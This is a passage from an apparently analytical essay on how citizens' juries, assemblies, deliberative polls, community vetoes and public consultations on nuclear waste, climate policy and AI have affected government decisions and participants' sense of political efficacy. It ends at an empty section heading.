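The South Australian government asked citizens whether the state should accept other countries' nuclear waste for payment. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended a storage facility in May 2016. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, an opponent's account, puts the planned imports at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste.

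The South Australian government first had a jury of 50 choose which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss, and then held more than 200 public sessions. Next, a jury of about 350 considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue nuclear waste disposal. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the jurors sat for six days and heard more than 100 witnesses, including safety experts, economists and Aboriginal representatives. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objected that the selection was not truly random, because it favoured people who had opted in.

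On 6 November 2016 two-thirds of South Australia's citizens' jury rejected "under any circumstances" the plan to store international nuclear waste in the state. According to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016), the jury's report questioned the plan's economics and safety and raised concerns about trust and the lack of consent, especially from Aboriginal people. The premier, Jay Weatherill, replied that he had to consider the views of the whole community. Eight days later he announced a referendum, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). The next day his government accepted all five of the commission's recommendations on expanding uranium exploration and mining (South Australian Hansard, 2016).

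The referendum never took place. Weatherill had made it conditional on support from both main parties, and the opposition Liberals announced their opposition to the plan within days of the jury's verdict. In June 2017 he said his government would not pursue it.

The jury probably hastened the end of the plan. Weatherill needed a sign of public support, but his own forum had shown opposition, which made it much safer for the Liberals to oppose him. But Aboriginal and environmental groups had campaigned against the plan for months, critics disputed the forecast profits, and the state would still have needed foreign customers and federal cooperation. The Liberals could have withdrawn their support even without the jury, and the referendum might have gone ahead despite the jury if they had kept supporting it.

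A vote in favour would have had less effect, since the plan would still have had to clear the other obstacles. As Bandura observed of political factions, stopping something is easier than changing it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how the experience affected the jurors' efficacy. After they said no, the premier looked for another route, and then the plan collapsed anyway, so they could have concluded either that officials listen or that they don't.

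### South Korea's two unfinished reactors

South Korea is the clearest case of a government doing what a nuclear forum recommended. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power and "completely scrap construction plans for new nuclear reactors" (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). But two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, were already 28.8% complete. Moon halted the work, critics protested, and he handed the decision on whether to finish them to an independent commission, promising to respect its recommendation.

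The commission telephoned about 20,000 people and then randomly selected 500 of them to resemble the population. Over a month, the 500 read briefing materials from organisations on both sides, heard rival experts and met in small groups, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Of the 500, 478 attended the orientation and 471 completed the final survey, in which 59.5% wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop. Aju Daily reported that the president's office accepted the result, even though it was a setback for his policy.

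Moon had publicly promised the opposite outcome, so the poll had real influence when judged by what would have happened without it. However, *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) argues that Moon used the poll to legitimise his longer-term phase-out, and that in South Korea and Taiwan the ruling party decides what citizens may discuss and how to interpret the result. Moon may also have regretted an expensive promise and welcomed a respectable way out of it.

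The participants also favoured using less nuclear power in future, which suited Moon. But the Financial News (2026) reported in January that the government of Lee Jae-myung, from Moon's own party, would go ahead with two more reactors, in effect abandoning the phase-out. Japan's forum had even less lasting effect. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in a deliberative poll that the government held in 2012. The cabinet moved towards a phase-out, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the goal.

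A vote by millions of people can affect policy less than a forum does if the government has not promised to act on the result. Huang and colleagues note that supporters of nuclear power in Taiwan won a national referendum by a wide margin in November 2018, but the government continued its policy of phasing it out.

A promise may also make the forum itself work better. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares the 2017 poll with an earlier South Korean forum on nuclear waste, which ran from 2013 to 2015 and used similar methods but failed to reach conclusions on the main issues. Shin and Lee argue that participants put in more effort when they think the government is likely to accept the result, which they judge from its announcements and past behaviour. This belief is external efficacy about a single decision. Shin and Lee also acknowledge that waste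 was the more sensitive subject and that the organisers had learned from the first attempt. Two cases can't separate these explanations, and it is much easier to answer yes or no about two half-built reactors than to decide where waste should go for thousands of years.

The published analyses concentrate on opinions. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, found that most participants kept their initial views and judged the issue by their values, especially their political ideology, though they became more sympathetic to the other side. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) concludes that learning deepened the political divide. Neither finding shows whether the 471 participants came away feeling more capable or better heard, and no published study seems to have asked them the standard efficacy questions. This is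 a serious gap because few forums have had so much power to show their members that government responds.

### What a day of deliberation did to 135 Finns

Researchers in Finland did measure efficacy, at a forum with no power. *Deliberation and Civic Virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008) describes an experiment in Turku on 18 November 2006 in which participants discussed whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear reactor. The researchers sent a survey and an invitation to 2,500 randomly chosen voters in the region. Of these, 592 returned the survey, 244 volunteered, and 135 came. Each participant received a €100 gift voucher.

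The event mostly reached people who needed it least, because the volunteers already had more internal efficacy and more trust in parliament than everyone else. Of those who took part, 21% had been on a peaceful demonstration, compared with 8% of people who only filled in the survey.

Participants took a quiz, read a briefing and questioned two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power for two hours. The researchers then randomly assigned them to 12 groups for three hours of moderated discussion. Six groups decided by secret ballot and six wrote a common statement. The researchers could therefore compare two ways of reaching a decision, but they had no randomly chosen group that did not deliberate. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä report in *Deliberative Discussion on Nuclear Power 2006* that volunteers who had not taken part also received the follow-up questionnaire in February 2007, but the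 2008 paper tests the effects only by comparing participants' answers with their earlier ones.

Participants learned a good deal, with the average number of correct answers to six questions covered by the briefing rising from 2.86 to 4.10. Yet they felt slightly less competent. Their agreement that politics is sometimes too complicated for an ordinary citizen to understand rose from 2.95 to 3.09 on a four-point scale, then fell to 3.00 by February. Their answers did not change on the other question about internal efficacy, whether they knew more about politics than most people, or on external efficacy, which covered whether voting has an influence and whether an ordinary citizen can affect politics.

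The dip may have reflected realism, since people who have just heard experts disagree for two hours have good reason to find the subject complicated. It was also small and temporary. Still, few other forums have raised internal efficacy either.

Trust in parliament rose from 2.76 to 2.87 on a four-point scale. Some of the gain remained in February, though the coming election in March 2007 may have affected those answers. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the issue made people see why they need to delegate decisions to elected representatives. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse could cite this as support for stealth democracy. Draper and Turow would presumably view it less favorably, because participants came to trust parliament more although it had promised them nothing and they had gained no influence over it.

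The largest lasting change was in what participants expected of other Finns. Their average agreement that Finns would save electricity in a shortage if asked rose from 3.08 out of 4 before the event to 3.40 at the end of the day, and was 3.30 three months later. Their own willingness to save also rose. Expecting others to do their part is an important ingredient of collective efficacy, which the usual questions about forums leave out. But almost nobody opposes saving electricity, and participants may have felt some pressure to give a public-spirited answer. Their readiness to take political action, such as contacting politicians or signing petitions, did not change.

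In the journal version, Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2010) report that knowledge, political trust and readiness for collective action increased more among people who had to write a common statement than among those who decided by ballot. Citizens' juries and assemblies usually write a common statement, so the results from the ballot groups may understate the effects those forums can have.

### A community's right to refuse

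After 2008 the British government invited communities to consider hosting the repository. Two borough councils in west Cumbria, Allerdale and Copeland, came forward with the county council. Copeland includes Sellafield, where many local people work. A review by CoRWM found that the government was supporting the councils' partnership well. In January 2013 the leaders of both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted seven to three against. All three councils had to agree, so the county's vote stopped the search, a policy that an expert committee had recommended and ministers had accepted.

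Canada provides an even stronger example, in which a vote stopped a nuclear waste plan more directly than any deliberative forum on the subject has. Ontario Power Generation, a publicly owned electricity company, wanted to bury its less radioactive waste near Lake Huron, and a federal panel supported the project in 2015. The company had promised not to build without the consent of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose traditional territory included the site. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against the project by 1,058 to 170, and the company gave it up.

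The NWMO's separate search for a used-fuel site ended in agreement. Twenty-two communities had expressed interest, and by 2024 two areas of Ontario remained. In South Bruce, in the south of the province, 51% of voters in a local referendum were willing to host the repository. In the north-west, the township of Ignace declared itself willing in July, and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to let the process continue to detailed site studies. The NWMO chose the north-western site later that month. Wabigoon Lake stressed that it had not yet approved the project, which leaves it with a good deal of bargaining power.

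Finland has used both a local veto and a citizen forum. Under Finnish law, the government cannot approve a nuclear facility if the host municipality objects. In 2000, Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for used fuel. In 2006, volunteers in Turku spent a day discussing whether to build another reactor, but they had no say in the decision.

In each of these places, the right to refuse gave people more influence than any forum except perhaps South Korea's. A veto doesn't depend on a minister's goodwill, and where a community holds a referendum, every adult can vote on whether to use it. South Bruce's referendum drew thousands of voters from one small municipality, while the NWMO's dialogue had 462 participants from all of Canada.

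However, a veto covers only one site, and people elsewhere have no part in it. Residents of South Bruce and Ignace could not decide whether Canada should keep producing waste.

A community veto also requires deciding who counts as the community. In Cumbria the county overruled the borough where the waste was already stored, and in 2014 the government decided that no single level of local government should have an absolute veto in future. In Canada, Eagle Lake First Nation went to court over the choice of the north-western site, which it says is in its territory.

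Money also complicates consent. Host communities can expect large payments, and some volunteer because they have few other prospects. A resident who votes yes because the town has lost its main employer has used real power but may feel more resigned than powerful.

Public deliberation and local decision-making can work together, since people who deliberate on nuclear waste often conclude that local residents should decide. South Australia's jurors objected to the lack of Aboriginal consent. Asia Business Daily reported that 80.1% of a 2020 South Korean citizens' panel on used fuel wanted scientists to assess possible sites and then a majority of local residents to agree.

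Another South Korean panel in 2020 had much less freedom. It considered whether to expand fuel storage at the Wolseong plant, which was due to run out of space in March 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* reports that 118 of its 145 members were in favour after three weeks of study. Civic groups in neighbouring Ulsan boycotted the process. The government decided to go ahead because construction had to begin that month to avoid shutting the plant down. With so little time left, a majority against expansion probably would not have carried the same weight.

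Nobody seems to have measured a community's sense of influence before and after it used a veto, so it is unknown whether a veto also strengthens that sense. Residents who stop a repository have better evidence that officials must listen to them than any forum member gets from a minister's letter. But in Copeland, supporters of the repository saw their own council overruled, and in South Bruce, nearly half of the voters lost their referendum. A survey of Ignace, South Bruce and some similar towns that never volunteered could compare winners, losers and people who had no vote. Without interviews from before the votes, though, it could not rule out that residents of the towns that volunteered already felt more influential than residents of the others.

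## Citizens' assemblies on climate change

South Korea's nuclear forum had one main question to answer, so anyone could see whether the president followed its advice. Climate assemblies make dozens of recommendations, on subjects from home insulation to meat, and governments usually adopt some and drop others. Judging an assembly's influence therefore involves counting the adopted recommendations, and people can reach very different totals for the same assembly.

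### How to measure influence

The usual way to measure an assembly's influence on policy is to list its recommendations and search later laws and plans for matching text. In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) calls this the "congruency approach". It takes so little effort that researchers can use it on many forums at once, but a match does not show where an idea came from.

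Suppose a city has already decided on eight climate measures, such as insulation grants and electric buses. It convenes an assembly, which hears from the city's own officials and recommends those eight measures plus two new ones. The city carries out its eight and drops the other two. It can truthfully announce that it adopted 80% of the recommendations, but it would have done the same without the assembly. Now suppose a second city's assembly recommends ten measures no official had considered, and the city adopts two. Its adoption rate is only 20%, but it has two policies it would not otherwise have had.

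Vrydagh's remedy is to use sources such as election programmes and coalition agreements to find out what the authorities wanted before the forum met. A recommendation can repeat those plans, add detail to them, introduce something new, reverse them or persuade the authorities to abandon them. He also distinguishes full from partial adoption, then interviews the officials involved to check the results.

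He tested the method on a panel of 40 randomly selected residents who spent four days in 2017 advising on a ten-year transport plan for Brussels. The panel put forward 74 ideas, and 48 of them (65%) had a match in the first version of the plan. But 16 of those matches were partial. For instance, the panel wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety in general, and the plan offered a bicycle police unit. Of the 32 ideas adopted in full, 25 repeated or elaborated on what the government had already said it wanted. Only seven of the panel's 74 ideas were both new and fully adopted.

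The government had also been selective, fully adopting 65% of the ideas that repeated its plans but only 23% of the new ones. Researchers call this cherry-picking. In a chapter of Jacquet and colleagues' book, Vrydagh reports a stronger case from a panel of 24 Flemish parents who advised on secondary schools in 2015 and 2016. The education minister fully adopted 49% of the ideas that repeated her plans and 10% of the new ones, without explaining why she left the others out. Font et al. (2018) found that local authorities were less likely to carry out proposals that were expensive or that challenged existing policy.

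A government that adopts only some of a panel's proposals is not necessarily acting in bad faith. The Brussels panel wanted a road toll that only people from outside the region would pay. Officials said European law forbids this, and they thought it would defeat the panel's aim of reducing traffic because many of the drivers were local. The plan therefore included a charge per kilometre for everyone. Vrydagh accepts that such reasons can be pretexts, but simply counting adopted proposals would make this decision look like a failure to listen.

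In one of his seven interviews, an official said of the panel's ideas that "content-wise I have discovered nothing", so officials may already have known even the seven that were missing from the published documents. But the interviews also showed that the panel had given the planners political support while the press was attacking them. The planners took its report as a sign that a silent majority favoured fewer cars, and the plan then passed through the regional cabinet without trouble.

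That was a lot to infer from 40 people. When the region and its boroughs began to close streets to through traffic in 2022, residents of some neighbourhoods protested, and Anderlecht withdrew its scheme. A mini-public can therefore make a government overconfident about what the wider public will accept.

### France's convention and the promise of "no filter"

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate followed the yellow vest protests of 2018, which began over a planned rise in fuel taxes. President Emmanuel Macron's government asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, at a cost of several million euros. About 130 experts advised them, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft legislation. The members agreed on 149 proposals.

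Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, describes how Macron later gave himself the right to reject some. He rejected three: a tax on dividends to pay for the transition, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a new passage in the preamble to the constitution. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, the government had formally committed itself only to a public response. Neither the president nor the convention could have obliged parliament to pass a law.

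The International Energy Agency's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* reports that Macron committed to carrying out the other 146 proposals. By February 2021 the government counted all 146 as either in force (75) or on the way (71), according to the environmental news site Natura Sciences (2021). But in a count published that June, Courant found that the government had accepted 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified or watered down 37%, and rejected 53%. In the most recent independent count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) concluded that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals and a modified form of another 51%.

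The two independent counts differ partly because of timing. Courant lists a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms among the boldest proposals missing from the government's climate bill. But a weight tax had entered French law through the budget. It took effect in 2022 for cars above 1,800 kilograms, and the government lowered the threshold to 1,600 in 2024. A count made too early or limited to one law will miss changes like this.

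The rest depends on what counts as adoption. The convention wanted every product and service to carry a carbon score. The government's bill made the score part of a broader environmental label that also covers matters such as natural resource use. Martin and Geoffron (2021) classed the proposal as implemented in *Tableau du Groupe d'appui*, the assessment by the convention's expert support group, and thought the broader label had advantages. A stricter judge could call the proposal modified, and a member who had argued for a simple carbon score might feel that the government had replaced the idea with its own.

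These percentages don't account for what the government already intended to do, which can change the verdict on an individual measure. The convention asked for a ban on domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The government had already chosen that limit in the spring of 2020, before the convention finished, when it made Air France give up routes under that limit in return for rescue loans. The convention probably helped extend this condition to every airline and make it permanent, which is a much smaller influence than a national ban suggests.

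Averchenkova and colleagues do find signs of wider influence. The convention put some new ideas on the agenda, since several of its proposals had not been part of the established political debate. The government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and it responded more to detailed ones. Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens' Assemblies in Member States* (2021) also concludes from the French case that assemblies have an impact when their recommendations are concrete. The causation might run the other way, though, because detailed proposals are easier to write on subjects that ministries and experts have already studied.

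The convention's members refused to propose a national carbon tax, though experts repeatedly recommended one. Some members suspected that Macron had called the convention to get their approval for the tax.

Macron's most visible promise was a referendum on adding the protection of the environment and biodiversity to the first article of the constitution. The government abandoned it in July 2021 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. Courant thinks that committing from the start to a referendum on the whole report would have prevented much of the cherry-picking. Polls in 2020 found that about three-quarters of the French public approved of the main proposals, so many of them might have passed. But the members had decided against putting most of their proposals to a referendum, and some later regretted it.

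Alice Mazeaud and Guillaume Gourgues argue in another chapter of Jacquet and colleagues' book that none of this should be called a betrayal. In their account, the French state has spent years creating more forums, but only when it can control the consequences. The government ran the convention without the independent commission that oversees public debates in France and without its own specialists in public participation, so no body outside the government was responsible for following the proposals through the ministries.

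### Ireland's committee and Britain's committees

*Reimagining the making of climate law and policy in citizens' assemblies* identifies the Irish, French and British assemblies as the world's first three national climate assemblies. The Irish one was the first and by far the shortest. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly consisted of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair. It had already considered abortion and the ageing population when it spent two weekends on climate change in the autumn of 2017. It made 13 recommendations, each supported by at least 80% of those voting.

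Unusually, the Irish parliament set up a special committee in 2018, with members from every main party, to consider the assembly's recommendations. It reported in March 2019, and the government published a climate plan that June. A 2021 law then committed Ireland to climate neutrality by 2050 and introduced five-year limits on emissions.

The carbon tax is the best test of the assembly's influence, because the government's intentions are on record. Eighty per cent of the assembly's members had said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, but ministers left the carbon tax unchanged in the October 2018 budget. The committee then backed a rise to at least €80 a tonne by 2030, and in October 2019 the government began raising the tax from €20. The assembly could not make ministers change their minds, but it led to a committee in which parties could share the blame for an unpopular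 tax.

Counting only the adopted recommendations would overstate the assembly's influence. Its members also voted, by 89%, for a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, but the committee did not take this up. Farming is a powerful interest in Ireland, and Font et al. would predict this result for a proposal that is costly and challenges existing policy. Ministers were also under pressure from elsewhere. Ireland faced penalties for missing European targets, pupils were striking over climate change, and the Green Party did well in the 2019 local and European elections and entered government a year later. The 2021 law probably owes more to the Greens than to the assembly's two weekends on climate change in 2017.

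Boswell, Dean and Smith (2022) argue in *Can citizen deliberation address the climate crisis* that climate assemblies need better integration into politics to have an impact. The Irish assembly supports their argument better than the French one does. Its recommendations went to a cross-party committee whose job was to work out what to do with them, while the French recommendations went to ministries that had often already opposed the ideas. But integration also has a drawback, because the Irish politicians who made the assembly's work effective were free to leave out the part they liked least.

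Climate Assembly UK also had a parliamentary sponsor, but a weaker one. Six House of Commons select committees, which scrutinise ministers but do not make policy, commissioned it in 2019. It brought together 108 people for six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic, to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The organisers considered people's attitudes to climate change when selecting members, which Courant thinks the French should have done to ensure a range of views. The Carnegie Endowment counts more than 50 recommendations in the assembly's 556-page report.

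The government had not asked for the report or made any promise about it. Where its later decisions matched the recommendations, this is often weak evidence of influence. The assembly wanted to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 to 2035, and in November 2020 ministers set a date of 2030. But in February 2020, when the assembly had only just begun its work, they had already announced a consultation on ending sales by 2035 or earlier. Most members also supported taxes that rise the more often people fly. This departed from existing policy, and the government did not adopt it.

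The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser on emissions, made clearer use of the assembly's report, drawing on it in its advice of December 2020. The assembly had suggested that people eat 20% to 40% less meat and dairy, and the committee recommended a 20% cut by 2030. Ministers did not adopt the target. Under Vrydagh's method, this would count as no influence on government policy, although the assembly had given the committee some evidence that the public might tolerate a proposal that politicians feared.

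### What the assemblies did to their members

Poland's Citizens' Assembly on Energy Poverty, the country's first national mini-public, provides the most direct evidence of how assemblies affect participants. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy?* reports that, besides gaining efficacy, the assembly's members were more interested in politics and more in favour of mini-publics. They also felt better informed, though this does not always mean knowing more. The Finns who discussed nuclear power, by contrast, did better on a quiz and found politics slightly more complicated.

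The researchers studied whether deliberation works on people who have lost faith in the system, in a country that had come through eight years of right-wing populist government. Dissatisfied and radical members changed no differently from the rest, but the researchers call this inconclusive because mini-publics tend to recruit people who are already politically engaged. Such people may be angry with the government, but they are very different from people who have stopped paying attention to politics.

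The Polish results do not show whether such gains survive a disappointing government response. Vrydagh warns that forums without real influence may produce frustration and eventually apathy. Testing this would require surveying members about their sense of efficacy before the forum, at its end, and after the government replied. No published study of a climate assembly seems to have done all three.

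In February 2021, eight months after handing in their proposals, 120 of the 150 members of the French citizens' assembly met online to mark the government's response out of ten. According to Natura Sciences, they gave 3.3 for how the government had taken up their proposals, and 2.5 for how far its decisions would help to reach the emissions target fairly. None of the six groups of proposals got a pass mark. The planned change to the first article of the constitution got the highest mark of any individual measure, 6.1, but the government abandoned it a few months later. The members gave 2.7 for the treatment of "ecocide" (severe damage to the environment), which they had wanted to make a crime and the government had turned into a lesser offence.

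Yet the same people gave 7.7 when asked whether citizens' conventions would improve French democracy, and 6 for their own convention's usefulness in fighting climate change. They seem to have judged the government separately from citizens like themselves. In political science terms, this looks like low external efficacy combined with a good deal of confidence in what ordinary people can do together. One member, Adeline, said that anyone can make good decisions given time and information.

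However, the marks do not measure efficacy. Nobody asked the members to mark the government's responsiveness before they started, so we cannot tell whether their opinion of it fell, and people who had first met because of the yellow vest protests may not have expected much. The 30 who stayed away could have been the most discouraged. The marks were also harsh partly because the members had been promised that their proposals would not be filtered. A government that carries out a fifth of a forum's proposals and adapts half of them has done more than most, but people who expected no filter will see that as a failure. Van Dijk and Lefevere's Flemish readers seemed to react similarly to partial adoption.

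Some of the French members stayed active despite their disappointment. William Aucant and six others wrote a "climate oath" that restated what the convention had agreed, and invited members and the public to sign it, much as the Colorado group had written to its representatives about human enhancement. But the French members had given up seven weekends or more to the subject, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a less committed person would react to being ignored.

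About two-thirds of the French public had heard of the country's climate convention by June 2020, far more than for most forums. That makes France a good place to study how an assembly affects people who did not take part. Researchers would need to find out whether people who followed the convention came to believe that citizens like them had influence, or learned from its aftermath that they did not.

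### Permanent climate assemblies

Most assemblies dissolve after they report, just as the government begins to decide what to do. A permanent assembly could follow its proposals through and return to those that ministers dropped. Vrydagh reports that the 2017 transport panel in Brussels contributed to making mini-publics a regular part of the regional parliament's work, an effect that could not be detected by searching the transport plan for matching text. Since 2019, the parliament has been able to form committees of 15 of its own members and 45 residents chosen by lot.

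The Brussels regional government went further in 2023 and set up a permanent climate assembly. Each round has a new group of residents, again chosen by lot, and a different subject, beginning with housing. The government has to say which recommendations it will follow and why it is rejecting others, and a few members stay on to monitor what it does. Milan created a standing assembly at about the same time as part of its air and climate plan, with new members every year until 2030.

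A duty to explain would have helped the Flemish parents, whose minister said nothing about the ideas she left out. It exposes cherry-picking but doesn't prevent it. It also works only if there is a government able to act. Brussels voted in June 2024, but the parties had still not formed a new regional government by the end of 2025. The outgoing ministers stayed in office with limited powers, so they could reply to an assembly but could hardly begin an expensive home renovation programme on its advice.

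So far there is no good evidence that making climate assemblies permanent has increased their influence. Nobody seems to have compared what happened to a standing assembly's recommendations with what happened to similar ones from a temporary assembly. Holding repeated assemblies can even make governments more cautious. Since its climate convention, France has held two more national conventions, one on the end of life and one on school reform. At the start of the latest, in 2025, its chair told members that they would not be writing the law, a more modest promise than Macron's.

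Permanence could still matter over a longer period. Smith (2024), in *Climate Assemblies*, a report for a European network of people who organise and study such assemblies, argues that citizens' involvement in climate policy has to answer people sceptical about the pace of change as well as those demanding urgent action, or it risks a backlash and the reversal of policies. An assembly that met every year could hear from both groups as a policy took effect. The Brussels transport panel had finished its work in 2017, so it could not respond when the protests began five years later.

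An assembly's success would also make its influence harder to measure. Vrydagh found matches for the Brussels panel's ideas in both the first and the final version of the transport plan, but only for the first could he tell which ideas politicians already wanted. Before the final version appeared, an election brought in a new government whose parties might have borrowed from the panel when they wrote their programmes, so he could no longer use those programmes as evidence of what politicians had wanted before the panel met. With a permanent assembly, this problem arises every year. If parties learned to anticipate the assembly's views, it would seem to be repeating their plans, and a method designed to identify assemblies with no influence would mistake a highly influential one for one of them.

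## Public forums and consultations on AI

The Brussels government must respond to its permanent climate assembly, and in autumn 2026 it assigned the assembly a topic close to AI. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 residents would advise on making digital technology sustainable, fair and open to all. Few people have had that kind of access to decisions about AI itself. Governments have more often relied on written consultations.

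### Written consultations

*Lost in Translation* compares three of these consultations, and few people replied to any of them. Australia's industry department took submissions on responsible AI for two months in mid-2023 and received 510, about one for every 50,000 residents. In early 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models that anyone can download and run. It received 326 comments, roughly one for every million Americans. Colombia's science ministry allowed just over a week for comments on a draft AI roadmap and heard from 73 people.

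Individuals sent 74% of the American comments but only 36% of the Australian ones that the government published. Most of the rest came from companies, universities, charities and trade associations. In Colombia, 58% of respondents were academics. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry, so the public round mostly brought in more people from the same groups.

None of the three governments tried hard to reach anyone else. The NTIA announced its consultation at Washington think tanks and in the official gazette, then asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft to its call for comments. Australia did more, holding round tables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Its consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. *Lost in Translation*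 suggests that the scandal made Australians more willing to take part. That would fit van Zomeren's finding that a specific grievance moves people more than a general one.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, though the ministry said it had analysed and used the responses. The NTIA's report did not show how the comments had affected it. Many commenters had opposed restrictions on downloadable models, and the report advised against them for the time being, but that agreement is not evidence that the comments influenced it. Australia published a response that linked particular submissions to actions, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The group's work ended in September 2024, and in December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of new mandatory safeguards.

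*Lost in Translation* concludes that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which at least explained what it had done with people's comments. The study relies on what governments published, so it would miss any comment that changed an official's mind but was never publicly acknowledged. It also did not question people who did not take part. Some of them may have felt powerless, but most had probably never heard of the consultations.

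The study cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which an average of 32% of people thought it likely that their government would adopt views expressed in a public consultation. The question comes close to measuring external efficacy for one form of oversight. Judging by the record on AI, even the 32% seem to have been somewhat optimistic.

### Panels convened by governments

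Taiwan's government has the best claim to have acted on the results of a public forum on AI. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs, a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll on AI and false information, which the lab describes in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The 447 participants spent an afternoon in small groups. According to the ministry, they wanted strict standards and penalties, and they wanted AI systems that damage the reliability of information to be suspended until someone has reviewed and improved them.

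Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, says more than 85% of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that rules on online advertisements became law two months later and that, according to official figures, investment scams using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) fell by more than 94% in 2025.

There are reasons to discount some of this. Tang is describing a project of Tang's own ministry. At the time, the ministry had promised only to treat participants' views as "important references". In July 2024, nearly four months after the forum, parliament passed the anti-fraud law that covers these advertisements. Since 2023, Taiwan's securities law had required online investment advertisements to identify who placed them, so by Vrydagh's method the forum partly repeated existing policy. Better enforcement could also account for much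 of the fall in scams.

Even so, the forum probably helped. Taiwan's government is wary of anything that looks like censorship, and it could point to a large group of citizens who wanted platforms regulated. The Brussels transport planners drew similar political support from a much smaller panel. However, the Taiwanese group was somewhat less representative of the population than Tang describes, since 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who work in the digital sector, according to Participedia.

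The organisers surveyed 436 participants before and after the discussion, which would have been a good opportunity to measure whether they felt more influential afterwards. However, the ministry's summaries focus on what participants recommended, and no published analysis seems to show whether they did.

Belgium's foreign ministry ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during the country's rotating presidency of the EU Council. Sixty randomly selected people met for three weekends and agreed on nine messages (Davies, 2024, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*). Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the messages as a general direction to follow, not specific measures for immediate use.

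The panel had little chance of influencing European law, and there is no sign that it changed any law. EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act, the union's main law on AI, on 21 May 2024, four days before the members presented their conclusions. Press Club Brussels noted that the members put more emphasis on deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment than the Act did. The prime minister told them that it was "up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, but he lost an election two weeks later. Missions Publiques also compared members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel, but attitudes to democracy are not the same as efficacy.

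The most closely reported American forum on AI took place in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in spring 2026, after journalists revealed that local governments in Washington were using ChatGPT to answer residents and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents, chosen to match the county's population, met for three weekends to advise on how the county should use AI. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* puts the starting number at 40, so some may have dropped out. Each member received $500. Many had never been involved in local government, which makes the group especially useful for studying whether forums can reach people who stay out of politics.

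The members learned that the county already used AI in several ways, including licence-plate cameras and a tool that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Hillary Moralez, one member, said of the decisions to use it, "I don't think that we had any input". The members approved 35 recommendations, each by a majority of at least 80%. They wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents, humans to make all final decisions, and an oversight board to classify and audit AI systems. Moralez had arrived hoping to stop the county using AI altogether and left thinking it could help with services such as translation.

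Before Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* reported that the county council would be expected to explain which proposals it would carry out and why. It also reported plans for an independent evaluation, which could measure efficacy. In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026), but there is no sign yet that it has turned any of the recommendations into law. Some assembly members told KNKX that they doubted the county's commitment, while others were optimistic.

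Several members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering them back to the agreed subject. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation ran the assembly, said that the facilitators had to focus on what the county controls directly. Yet in June the council paused the building of data centres for at least six months while it wrote permanent rules (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly could have advised on a decision that the council was about to make. Instead, a few members wrote environmental proposals in their spare time, which the final report included as an appendix.

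### Panels that no government had promised to answer

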